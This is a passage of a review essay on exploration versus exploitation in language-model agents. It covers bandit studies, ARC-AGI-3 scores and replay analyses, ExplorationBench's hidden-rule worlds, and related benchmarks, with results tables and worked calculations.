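Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's word choices more random, didn't change how models explored in either game. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and warns that extra randomness may just produce badly formatted answers.

### When the arms have names

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) also found early commitment. Models chose 50 times which of two other agents should do a job. They typically settled on one agent within a few rounds and kept choosing it until the end, and in many runs it was the worse of the two.

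The wording of a problem can also make a model stop exploring. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) used three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25. They labeled the arms with random strings, with accurate names ("Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest"), or with the names of the best and worst arms swapped. The table shows regret from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

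| Player | Random strings | Accurate names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The rewards had no noise, so trying each arm once would have revealed the best one. A regret of 0.79 means a model mostly kept choosing the arm called "Highest", which paid 25. Subtracting 100 from every reward leaves the problem mathematically unchanged, but the models then explored much more and relied less on the names. They seem to treat any positive reward as good enough.

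### Re-testing a good result or trying something new

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (October 2026) tested how models divide a limited number of measurements between exploration and verification. Each model had 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates in a simulated laboratory. Each measurement had an error of about 7%, and the model could use it to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. Only 7% of candidates worked, and the laboratory rejected orders for the rest.

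Suppose two candidates are really worth 7.6 and 8.0. After one measurement of each, the worse one looks better about 31% of the time. Measuring each four times reduces this to about 16%, but uses eight of the 60 measurements.

The table shows the share of measurements used for re-tests and the true value of the final choice, on an artificial set of candidates and on data from the real protein GB1. The best possible value is 8.76 in both.

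| Player | Re-tests, artificial | Final choice | Re-tests, GB1 | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The scripted rule tries small changes to its best candidate so far and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. It beat every model on the artificial set. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the rule on GB1, but that lead is uncertain.

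Models re-tested heavily mainly because they lacked ideas for new candidates, though the behavior can look like caution. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 spread its 60 measurements over an average of only 2.4 different candidates. The three models that re-tested most did so less when they received a list of untried candidates, but a summary of their own results made little difference. They also re-tested heavily when measurements were exact and repeating them could add no information.

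Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem and often chose a winner after a single measurement. Replacing its last round with re-tests of its leading candidates recovered only about a quarter of what it lost by choosing the wrong candidate. The models had no tools, so these results don't show how well they would do if they could write and run a search program.

### Inferring errors from moves on a map

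In a bandit, the agent can choose any arm at every turn. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead had agents move around a grid, discovering it cell by cell. Some cells held tasks with meaningless names, and the agent had to complete certain tasks before others to reach a goal. The researchers judged each move by what the agent had discovered so far, without looking at its reasoning.

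| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready | Unvisited cells | Exploration error |
| The goal is ready | The goal | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, nothing is left to explore | Those tasks | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, unvisited cells remain | Either | Both |

A move is wasted if it neither reaches a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. This test alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth midway between two unvisited cells, because every step brings it closer to one of them. The metric therefore also counts loops, and any cell or connection that the agent uses more than twice without making progress. The pacing agent makes its first error on its third step.

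Across 13 models, exploration error (on a logarithmic scale) explained almost all the variation in success (R² = 0.947), while exploitation error explained almost none (R² = 0.006). Park and colleagues conclude that low exploration error strongly predicts success. That holds for these maps, but the correlations don't show that exploitation matters little or that better exploration caused the success.

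An agent can't finish without finding the tasks, so the setup almost guarantees that poor exploration leads to failure. An agent that finds few tasks also has few chances to make exploitation errors, so its low error rate may mean little. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the rates depend on the path each agent takes and shouldn't serve as complete measures of quality. Stronger models may also do better at everything, which could produce the same correlation.

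Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Of four prompts given to GPT-4.1, the one that told it to prioritize exploration produced the lowest exploration error and the highest success rate, which supports a causal link between the two for that model. When the harness kept a record of visited cells and known tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93%, and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Much of its exploration error therefore probably came from poor memory of where it had been. Exploitation error also fell, from 0.160 to 0.044, so we can't tell from this experiment which improvement contributed more to the higher success rate.

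The metric also doesn't measure how well an agent balances exploring and exploiting. When an agent could do either, it can get a perfect score by always exploring or by never exploring. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to go straight to known tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept exploring on the way, and both always succeeded.

In *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025) measure exploration by the value of what the agent has found. Suppose the best possible score in a maze is 27, a perfect player with only the agent's knowledge could score 20, and the agent scores 12. The agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible one, is 15. Of that, 7 comes from what it hasn't discovered and 8 from failing to make the best use of what it has. This measure is easier to interpret than a count of wasted moves, but it requires calculating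 the perfect player's score, which is impractical in many environments.

### Putting a price on a probe

A model might explore better if it knew how much each probe reduces its reward and how likely the probe is to help. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) test this in *Calibrate-Then-Act* with a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize worth 1. The model can guess immediately or look inside boxes first, but each look multiplies the final reward by γ.

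Suppose the chances for three boxes are 60%, 30% and 10%. Guessing immediately earns 0.6 on average. Looking first is better than guessing if γ is 0.9, since it earns 0.864, but it earns only 0.45 if γ is 0.5.

Ding and colleagues say the best policy is to guess when the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to look in that box. The first part is right, because looking first can't earn more than γ. The second part can be wrong when there are three or more boxes. For example, if three boxes are equally likely and γ is 0.4, guessing earns 0.33 on average and looking first earns at most 0.27.

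Qwen3-8B followed the stated policy in 23% of puzzles without the probabilities and in 94% with them. When its reasoning was turned off, having the probabilities didn't help.

In practice, someone has to estimate these probabilities. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 62 points on average, and a statistical correction reduced this to 3. With the corrected estimates, the model's average reward for deciding when to look something up rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. In a file-reading task, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning always ran tests before trying its code, even when the penalty for testing was relatively high. Adding the estimates raised its reward from 0.259 to 0.268. The method helps a model take such penalties into account, but so far the gains on realistic tasks are small.

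### When the rule changes without notice

Like R-MAX, language models can go on trusting a fact that is no longer true. In Wang, Lai and colleagues' *AdaExploreBench* (2026), an agent chooses among four levels of intervention in simulated cases from fields such as healthcare and finance. A hidden rule determines the best level from some of the facts in each case. The agent can probe the rule by inventing cases and seeing how much each level would have earned. Partway through, one relevant fact stops mattering and another replaces it, while the effect of a third reverses. Nobody tells the agent that the rule has changed, but its earnings may fall as a result.

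In the table, an accuracy of 0% matches random choice and 100% is perfect. The last column shows how well the agent identified what had changed, with a maximum score of 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Different probes | Recognition of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 26 |
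| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10 |

The most direct way to check whether a rule still holds is to repeat an old probe. DeepSeek repeated an average of 16 probes after the change, compared with 10 for Gemini and 7 for GPT-6 Sol, but it was worse than both at recognizing changes. Repeating a probe helps only if the old and new rules give different results for it and the agent works out why the results differ.

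Keeping the rule fixed raised average accuracy by 6.2 points, though it made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol. Leaving past cases visible gave agents more evidence without probing for it and raised accuracy by 9.4 points. Qwen3.8-27B did worse with this extra evidence and also cut back its probing the most.

### Exploration from a greedy objective

Designers may not need to reward exploration separately. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a small Llama model only to maximize reward, with no bonus for novelty. They expected it to explore if the same problem came up repeatedly, it could remember earlier attempts, and training counted rewards from later attempts.

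The model scored 0.70 with three arms and the same problem repeated about 30 times, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect. Thompson sampling scored 0.61. The model's score fell to 0.04 when the problem usually changed after every attempt, and to −0.05 when its memory was very short.

Ignoring rewards from later attempts hardly affected the bandit results, but it lowered the score in a grid maze from 0.67 to 0.41. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's value estimates vary unpredictably with the details of its history, so always choosing the highest estimate works somewhat like the random draws in Thompson sampling.

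These results show that a model can learn to explore without a special reward for exploring. But the training data came from agents choosing at random, and the researchers also filled the model's memory with random play before each test. So the model never had to discover useful experience from scratch, which is the problem standard algorithms failed to solve in Montezuma's Revenge.

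## ARC-AGI-3, games whose rules nobody states

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based games that look like simple video games. Players of a bandit game know what the options are and that more reward is better, but nobody tells players of these games what the controls do, what the rules are or how to win. According to the Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games test how well a player explores, builds a model of the game, works out the goal and plans.

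The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The controls are at most five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The Foundation has published 25 of the games and keeps 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition.

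Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of those ten people finished every level. The Foundation bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, so the statement doesn't mean that a typical person would finish them all.

### The price of a move

An agent's score on a level is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions.

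| Agent's actions | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 21 | 91% |
| 30 | 44% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |

The first action above the baseline lowers the score by nine points, while the 41st action lowers it by about one. A little extra exploration therefore reduces the score sharply, but long searches of slightly different lengths score almost the same. To save money, the Foundation stops an agent after five times the human median number of actions, which is 100 here. An agent that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, but never more than 100% on a whole game.

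The people who set the baseline were also seeing the games for the first time, so it already includes some exploration. An agent loses points only if it needs more exploration than they did. Reasoning and tool calls don't lower the score, which favors an agent that can think through an experiment instead of carrying it out.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first level and gets stuck on the second scores only 6.7%. Exploring lowers the score least on the first level, which has the smallest weight, and what the agent learns there can help on every later level.

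Exploring for billions of frames, as Go-Explore did, would be useless under these rules. When the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of four leading models.

### A win that verified nothing

On ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the public games to find out why models failed. The researchers wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three common failures.

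The most frequent failure was noticing what an action does without working out what it is for. In the game cd82, Opus knew by its fourth step that one key rotates a container, and by its sixth that another key pours or dips paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it to copy the target picture.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from their training data, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. It based its theory of the whole game on one visual resemblance and used actions to test moves that made sense only in Breakout.

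The third failure was to win a level without understanding why. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleports the active character. The theory was wrong, but the level was forgiving enough to win anyway. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects. There Opus turned its mistaken theory into a firmer one, that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered. Its score for the game was 2.04%.

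Winning the first level was poor evidence for the teleporting theory, because the correct theory allowed the same win. Suppose an agent gives the correct theory a 30% chance and the teleporting theory 70%. If both predict that a series of clicks will finish the level, and it does, the chances are still 30% and 70%. To learn which theory is right, the agent has to try an action for which they predict different results. Clicking on an empty cell might have been enough, since a teleporting character should appear there. After 37 actions, one more would have lowered the score for that level by only about 5% of its value.

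An agent can also form a correct theory on one level and still go wrong on the next. In ar25, Opus understood on the first level that movements were mirrored. On the second, it discovered after 227 steps that the mirror's axis could move, but then started inventing rules about punching holes.

### Committing too early and never committing

The two models scored similarly low but tended to make opposite mistakes. Opus was better at discovering how a control worked, but it then settled on a theory too soon and acted on it aggressively. In the game cn04, it had found by step 23 the right way to rotate and place a piece. But it wrongly aimed to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was treating an irrelevant change in the top row as progress.

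GPT-5.5 considered more theories and was more likely to mention the right one, but less likely to act on it. In ar25, it identified the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, it recognized two target outlines and a second character that the player could switch to, but never made a plan that used them.

A stricter test before accepting a theory might have helped Opus, but it would probably have made GPT-5.5 do worse, because GPT-5.5 needed a rule for when to stop looking for alternatives. Its low score also shows that doubt lowers scores in these games, since every action used to recheck an answered question counts against the agent.

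The study gives examples of the failures but no counts. GPT-5.5 also didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the researchers prompted it to describe its thinking in separate runs. Those descriptions may not match what happened in the scored runs.

### Nine months of scores

Scores rose very fast after that. In July 2026, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was nearly 20 times GPT-5.5's score, and suggested that models might master the benchmark by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra mastered it in September. The table gives scores with two kinds of harness. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses old material when the conversation gets long.

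| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, when it worked at maximum effort and the harness preserved its reasoning. A model that understood a game generally played it about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more trials than people even in games it could finish.

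Astra saved actions partly by using a lot of computation, which the score doesn't include. The maximum-effort run on 55 hidden games cost $17,332, or about $315 per game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Spending more on computation to take fewer actions may be worthwhile where a bad action could destroy something, but it makes less sense where a bad trial does little harm, as on Yahoo's front page.

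### What the model remembers between moves

Astra's best scores with the two harnesses come from different effort settings, so the fairest comparison is at equal effort. Preserving its reasoning raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort and from 17.5% to 98.0% at low effort. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so extra reasoning about each move made little difference.

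This is strong evidence that much of Astra's trouble with the standard harness came from lost memory. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to reconstruct its theory from its notes, including which ideas it has already ruled out and why. Preserving the reasoning also cut token use by 49% across the runs in which both harnesses led to a solution. Some of GPT-5.5's repeated returns to old theories may have come from forgetting rather than indecision, though the replay study can't separate the two.

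Better memory doesn't fully explain Astra's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got GPT-5.6 Sol to 38.3% with the same two features, far below Astra. François Chollet, the Foundation's co-founder, accepted such settings as fair if they are general-purpose and available to every customer, but he did not accept harnesses designed around the benchmark.

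Astra's notes were unusually precise. In the game s5i5, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colors of two mechanisms. Another note listed the coordinates of the button for each operation. In wa30, it tracked the turn, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. A model with notes like these can plan several moves ahead without trying each one in the game.

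The Foundation didn't test Astra without this notation, so nobody knows how many points the notation added. Astra also had its notes in the standard harness but scored much lower there, so the notes were evidently a poor substitute for the full reasoning behind them.

In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrols, and another that compared predictions with what happened. This check needs no extra actions, because every move already produces a result to compare. It also tests much more than winning does. Opus kept its wrong theory of ka59 because it won the level, but a program that predicted the effect of every click would have had many chances to expose the error. The 99.9% score didn't come from this set-up, so these checks can't explain it.

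*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness built around this kind of checking. The model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and only then uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% in the Foundation's test. Schema changes much else besides verification. Its designers also reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, but reruns are unlikely to explain such a large gain.

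### The December competition

The Foundation's competition is a different kind of test because the winning systems are open source and run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the Foundation announced on 4 December. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives margins that put the second-placed team at 71.16% and NVIDIA's team third at 59.30%. There were 4,923 teams.

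Tufa had also won an interim prize in June with The Duck, a system built on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. ARC Prize explains that the model plays by writing and running Python code, and that the harness drops the oldest messages to make room for new ones. The team found that the model played worse when given hand-made tools.

Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's paper prize with a harness that keeps a complete record of what the model has seen and done and lets the model search it with code. With an early harness from Fox's team at Duke University, also built around searching past moves with code, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The team had developed that harness on three public games, and *ARC-AGI-3* treats the result as evidence that strategies built for familiar games don't carry over reliably to unfamiliar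 ones.

### Winning the public games without understanding them

High scores on the public games say little about exploration. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, reports finding a way to win all 25 without intelligent exploration:

- ten with a single blind action
- five with an action chosen after seeing what it does
- nine by repeating one action, between about 30 and 200 times
- one by trying a variety of actions.

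Many of these wins are doubtful. The Foundation's design rules require at least six levels per game, so one action shouldn't be able to finish a game. Liew also found that in 18 of the 25 games, a click with missing coordinates crashes the software, which then records a win. The games Liew reports winning by pressing the same key 50 times include tu93, the maze for which Astra wrote three programs. Software errors seem more likely than easy games to explain at least some of these results.

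Liew's own agent, AERA, separates exploration from verification. It explores first, then takes one to three actions that could refute its best theory, and only then makes a plan. If something unexpected happens, it goes back to exploring. With a very small language model and one exploratory action per game, AERA won one to four of the 25 games in each of eight runs, while an agent that acted at random won none.

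These results only weakly support AERA's design. In the runs that Liew examined, its most reliable win, in the game ft09, came right after a software error. A simpler agent that alternated between reasoning and acting, with no separate verification phase, won eight games. Liew points out that this agent could explore throughout its 50 actions, so the comparison isn't fair to AERA.

A simpler reason to distrust public scores is that a program can get 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The Foundation has released such a program and leaves public-set results off its official leaderboard. Schema's public-game score of 95.35% has this weakness, but Astra's scores and the competition results don't, because they come from hidden games.

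### What a deterministic game leaves out

Even in hidden games, rules are unusually easy to check because the games are deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one failed prediction refutes a rule, as long as the agent has described the situation completely.

In a noisy world, the agent would have to repeat the test. Suppose an effect appears seven times in ten if a rule is right and three times in ten if it is wrong, and the agent starts with even odds. To become 99% sure either way, it needs six more results favoring one answer than the other, which takes about 15 tests on average. An agent that accepted or rejected the rule after one test would be wrong 30% of the time.

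The games are forgiving in other ways too. Unlike in AdaExploreBench, the rules don't change without notice, and a failed attempt uses up actions but does no lasting damage. Every game has a definite goal, which at least two people new to the game have already reached. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra's score makes it a general intelligence.

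## ExplorationBench, finding a rule and using it

An agent can lose an unfamiliar game because it never finds a rule or because it misapplies one it has found. ARC-AGI-3 scores don't separate these two failures. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measures them separately in two artificial worlds, released in September. A system first runs experiments in a world, then lists the rules it has inferred, and finally solves new problems without tools.

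### Two worlds with partly false manuals

AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 hidden rules. Its manual describes how the commands would normally behave and is often wrong. For example, a command called SHATTER multiplies, and no command adds.

The language also silently changes every whole number in a program by combining it with 27 using XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. In binary, 100 is 1100100 and 27 is 0011011. They differ in every digit, so EMIT(100) prints 127, which is 1111111 in binary.

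That output doesn't show whether the rule is XOR or addition, because 100 XOR 27 and 100 + 27 are both 127. Testing 32 wouldn't help either, since both give 59. EMIT(1) would, because XOR gives 26 and addition gives 28. Inside functions, the language uses 53 instead of 27, so a system that experiments only outside functions will learn a rule that fails on 69 of the 70 test tasks.

AlienLogic is a formal proof system with 24 altered rules. One of them lets a proof cite each premise only once. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, but under this rule a proof can't take both "p" and "not p" from the single premise "p and not p". Some familiar theorems therefore become unprovable, and a system being tested earns credit for them only by declining to prove them.

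Every system starts with the manual and a few worked examples, then explores for four rounds of up to 12 tool calls each. A call runs a program or checks a proof and returns the result. Before the first round and after every round, the researchers copy the conversation, turn off the tools and give the copy 70 tasks, with three attempts at each. A program marks every answer. The researchers then discard the copy, so the system learns nothing from the test. They gave ten systems three runs in each world and ranked them by their best run.

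### Does it matter who chooses the probes?

To find out what produces the gains, the researchers varied where the evidence came from. The table shows final accuracy in AlienCode.

| Source of evidence | Runs per system | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| System's own probes, best run | 3 | 67.4% |
| System's own probes, average run | 3 | 43.0% |
| Replay of the probes from its best run | 1 | 41.2% |
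| Fixed probes, the same for every system | 1 | 5.7% |
| More thinking, no feedback | 1 | between 0.5% and 11.0% |

*ExplorationBench* attributes the fall from 67.4% to 41.2% to the loss of choice, because the replayed probes return identical results. But it compares the best of three runs with a single run. Even if choosing made no difference, the best of three random runs would beat a fourth 75% of the time. Systems did better with their own probes in nine of ten cases, and at those odds, nine or more wins would occur by chance about 24% of the time. The average run scored only slightly higher than the replay.

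Scores also vary widely by chance even when the evidence is the same. One system, Hy4 preview, replayed the same probes three times and scored 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7%. The evidence that choosing one's own probes helps is therefore weak. There is much stronger evidence that the quality of the probes matters, since replayed probes beat fixed ones by 35 points in one run of each.

In AlienLogic, systems did equally well whether they chose their own probes or were given the replay. The replay beat fixed probes by a median of 22 points.

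Thinking without feedback can make a system abandon correct rules (false rejection) even when no evidence contradicts them. From the worked examples alone, Kimi K3 stated 16 of AlienCode's 31 rules correctly. After four more rounds of thinking, it stated only one correctly and marked 27 as unknown. Because 32 became 59 and 9 became 60, it concluded that there was no reliable offset. Its first report had already explained the 59 as 32 XOR 27 and the 60, which occurred inside a function, as 9 XOR 53.

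### The probe that exposed two rules

Two rules about list positions affect 51 of AlienCode's 70 tasks. PLUCK takes one item from a list and CARVE takes a section, and both count positions differently from how the manual describes. PLUCK, for instance, counts from one instead of zero.

GPT-5.6 Sol exposed both rules with a single call in its first round. It used the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and gave PLUCK the numbers 27, 26, 25 and −28. It chose these numbers to account for XOR, which the language would use to turn them into positions 0, 1, 2 and −1, where −1 means the last item. The results would be 1, 2, 3 and 4 under the manual's rule, but they are 4, 1, 2 and 3 under the real rule because position 0 wraps around to the end of the list. Since all four items were different, any shift would show in the results. The same call also tested CARVE.

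After that round, the system stated 28 rules correctly, up from 8, and its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 81.9%. On the 51 tasks that use the two rules, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 80.4%. The published figures imply a similar rise on the other 19 tasks, from 14% to 86%, so the single probe can't explain the whole improvement. The system must have learned other important things in the same round, which allowed up to 12 calls.

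Similar large gains occurred in other runs. Accuracy rose by at least 30 points in a single round 13 times, and in 12 of those rounds the system stated the CARVE rule correctly for the first time. But a round that reveals one rule often reveals several, so these counts don't show how much each rule contributed to the gains.

### Stating every rule and still failing

When a system had correctly stated every rule a task required, it still solved the task only 73.4% of the time. Small slips could account for much of the failure rate. If a program needs five numbers translated through XOR and the system gets each one right 94% of the time, it will get all five right only 73% of the time. The system can't run the program during the test to catch mistakes, so an agent with tools would probably do better.

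Two runs by Kimi K3 show how much damage one missing rule can do.

| Rounds completed | Run 2: rules stated correctly | Run 2: accuracy | Run 3: rules stated correctly | Run 3: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1.4% | 3 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 12.9% | 12 | 12.4% |
| 2 | 14 | 15.2% | 27 | 81.0% |
| 3 | 19 | 7.6% | 28 | 82.9% |
| 4 | 22 | 5.7% | 28 | 79.0% |

In one task, the system had to write a function that returns the last item of a list. In run 2, it correctly worked out that it needed position 0, and wrote 27 because 27 XOR 27 is 0. But inside a function, the language XORs numbers with 53 instead of 27, so 27 became 46, which is far beyond the end of the list. The system should have written 53. It had stated the rule about functions before exploring, but left it out of every later report. Its accuracy fell while its list of correct rules kept growing.

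A list of stated rules is therefore a poor test of what a system can do. It can also make a system look less capable than it is. Run 3 reached 81.0% before it stated the rule about functions, and systems solved 34.6% of the tasks for which they had misstated a required rule. Accuracy on new problems is a better test, although it takes more resources to measure.

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) taught agents unusual rules for operating a computer or a simulated robot and found a wider gap. After watching video demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about the computer rules correctly but completed only 57.7% of the tasks. With the robot, it answered 98.0% correctly and completed 19.6%. These figures overstate the difficulty of applying a rule the agent understands, because recognizing a rule in a list of options is easier than stating it, and a robot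 arm can fail for reasons unrelated to the rule.

### When someone supplies the rules

Giving a system the complete rules shows whether its main difficulty is finding them or using them. In AlienLogic, systems that received the rules before exploring scored between 95.7% and 100%, while the best run without them reached 81.0%, so almost all of the difficulty was in finding the rules.

In AlienCode, systems given the same help scored only 28.6% to 85.2%. Seven of the ten systems did better in their best exploring run than when they received the rules, though only five did better in their average exploring run. Systems that explored first and then received the rules usually scored highest, beating those that received the rules at the start in 26 of 30 comparisons, by a median of 14.5 points. Exploring had given them practice with the language as well as knowledge of it. A harness like the one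 in *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which has an agent explore without a task and then passes on a written summary, could lose the benefit of that practice if the summary contained only the rules.

In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in September with puzzles in which an agent draws a path across a grid. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid, and the game highlights the cells where a submitted path breaks a rule. The best of 18 models, Claude Fable 5, solved 24% of the levels in the private games.

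On a separate set of eight games, the researchers supplied the true rules in some runs and general advice of the same length in others. Scores measure efficiency over the first five levels, much as in ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | No help | General advice | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training on other puzzles | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |

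The two strongest models struggled mainly to find the rules, as in AlienLogic. The smaller Qwen model could hardly use the rules even when it was given them. Reinforcement learning on puzzles with hidden rules raised its score by about 8 points when it had to find the rules, and by almost 38 when it was given them. So in this test, the training improved the model's use of rules much more than its ability to discover them.

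*Visual Cipher Bench* (2026) also suggests that strong models find it harder to discover a rule than to use one. On tasks that required finding a rule from a few examples, only 5 of 870 attempts succeeded. In a test on ten tasks of several kinds, leading models usually finished the task once they received the core rule.

Agents sometimes fail because they don't know what to investigate. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) had agents build electrical circuits in Minecraft. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 26.0% to 52.5% when hints named the topics to study, such as the direction of a signal, without giving any answers. A separate agent that ran controlled experiments raised it further, to 64.0%.

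### Confidence levels and marks of dispute

An agent in Witness keeps a list of up to 15 rules, which the harness shows it at every turn. Rules with a confidence of 0.8 or more carry a tick, and those with conflicting evidence carry the label "DISPUTED". The prompt tells the agent to:

- record a rule only after at least two supporting observations
- keep its confidence at or below 0.5 if it is unsure
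- ignore rules with a confidence below 0.2
- delete a rule once the evidence against it equals or outweighs the evidence for it.

This lets an agent act on a provisional rule without treating it as settled. But a rule with five successes and one failure would stay on the list with a warning, although one failure is enough to refute a rule in a deterministic game. Keeping the rule can still be useful, because it may only need an exception. In AlienCode, "combine every number with 27" fails inside functions, and a system that deleted it after the first failure would lose a mostly correct rule.

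Ning and colleagues didn't test the confidence marks separately, so their effect is unknown. They did try rewarding a model during training for proposing rules that survived to the end of a successful game, but this worked no better than giving every step of the game equal credit. They suggest that a false rule can also survive, as the teleporting theory did in ARC-AGI-3.

*EvoBelief* (2026) describes a stricter approach in which an agent runs experiments to test its rules and can't act on a rule after only one success. In one game, an experiment supported the rule that a door opens when the agent holds the blue key. The rule didn't account for whether the door was already open, and the agent dropped it within three decisions of a failure. In development tests, the agent scored 79.2 with these experiments and 0.4 without them.

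### When to stop exploring

Progress in AlienCode came in sudden jumps, which makes it hard to know when to stop exploring. The largest gain came in the first round for GPT-5.6 Sol, the second for Claude Opus 5 and the third for Grok 4.6. For two other systems it came in the last round, and they were still improving when the budget ran out. An agent that stopped after one disappointing round would often miss its largest gain. An agent can also stop too soon by treating its knowledge as complete, as one did in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) after a single failed combination.

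Scores can also fall when a run continues. Six of the 30 AlienCode runs ended at least 3 points below an earlier score, including both of the Kimi K3 runs in the table. Some of these falls may be noise. Scores for repeated answers from the same system had a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points, so the difference between two three-answer averages could have a standard error of almost 4 points. Noise is less likely to explain Run 2's fall of 9.5 points.

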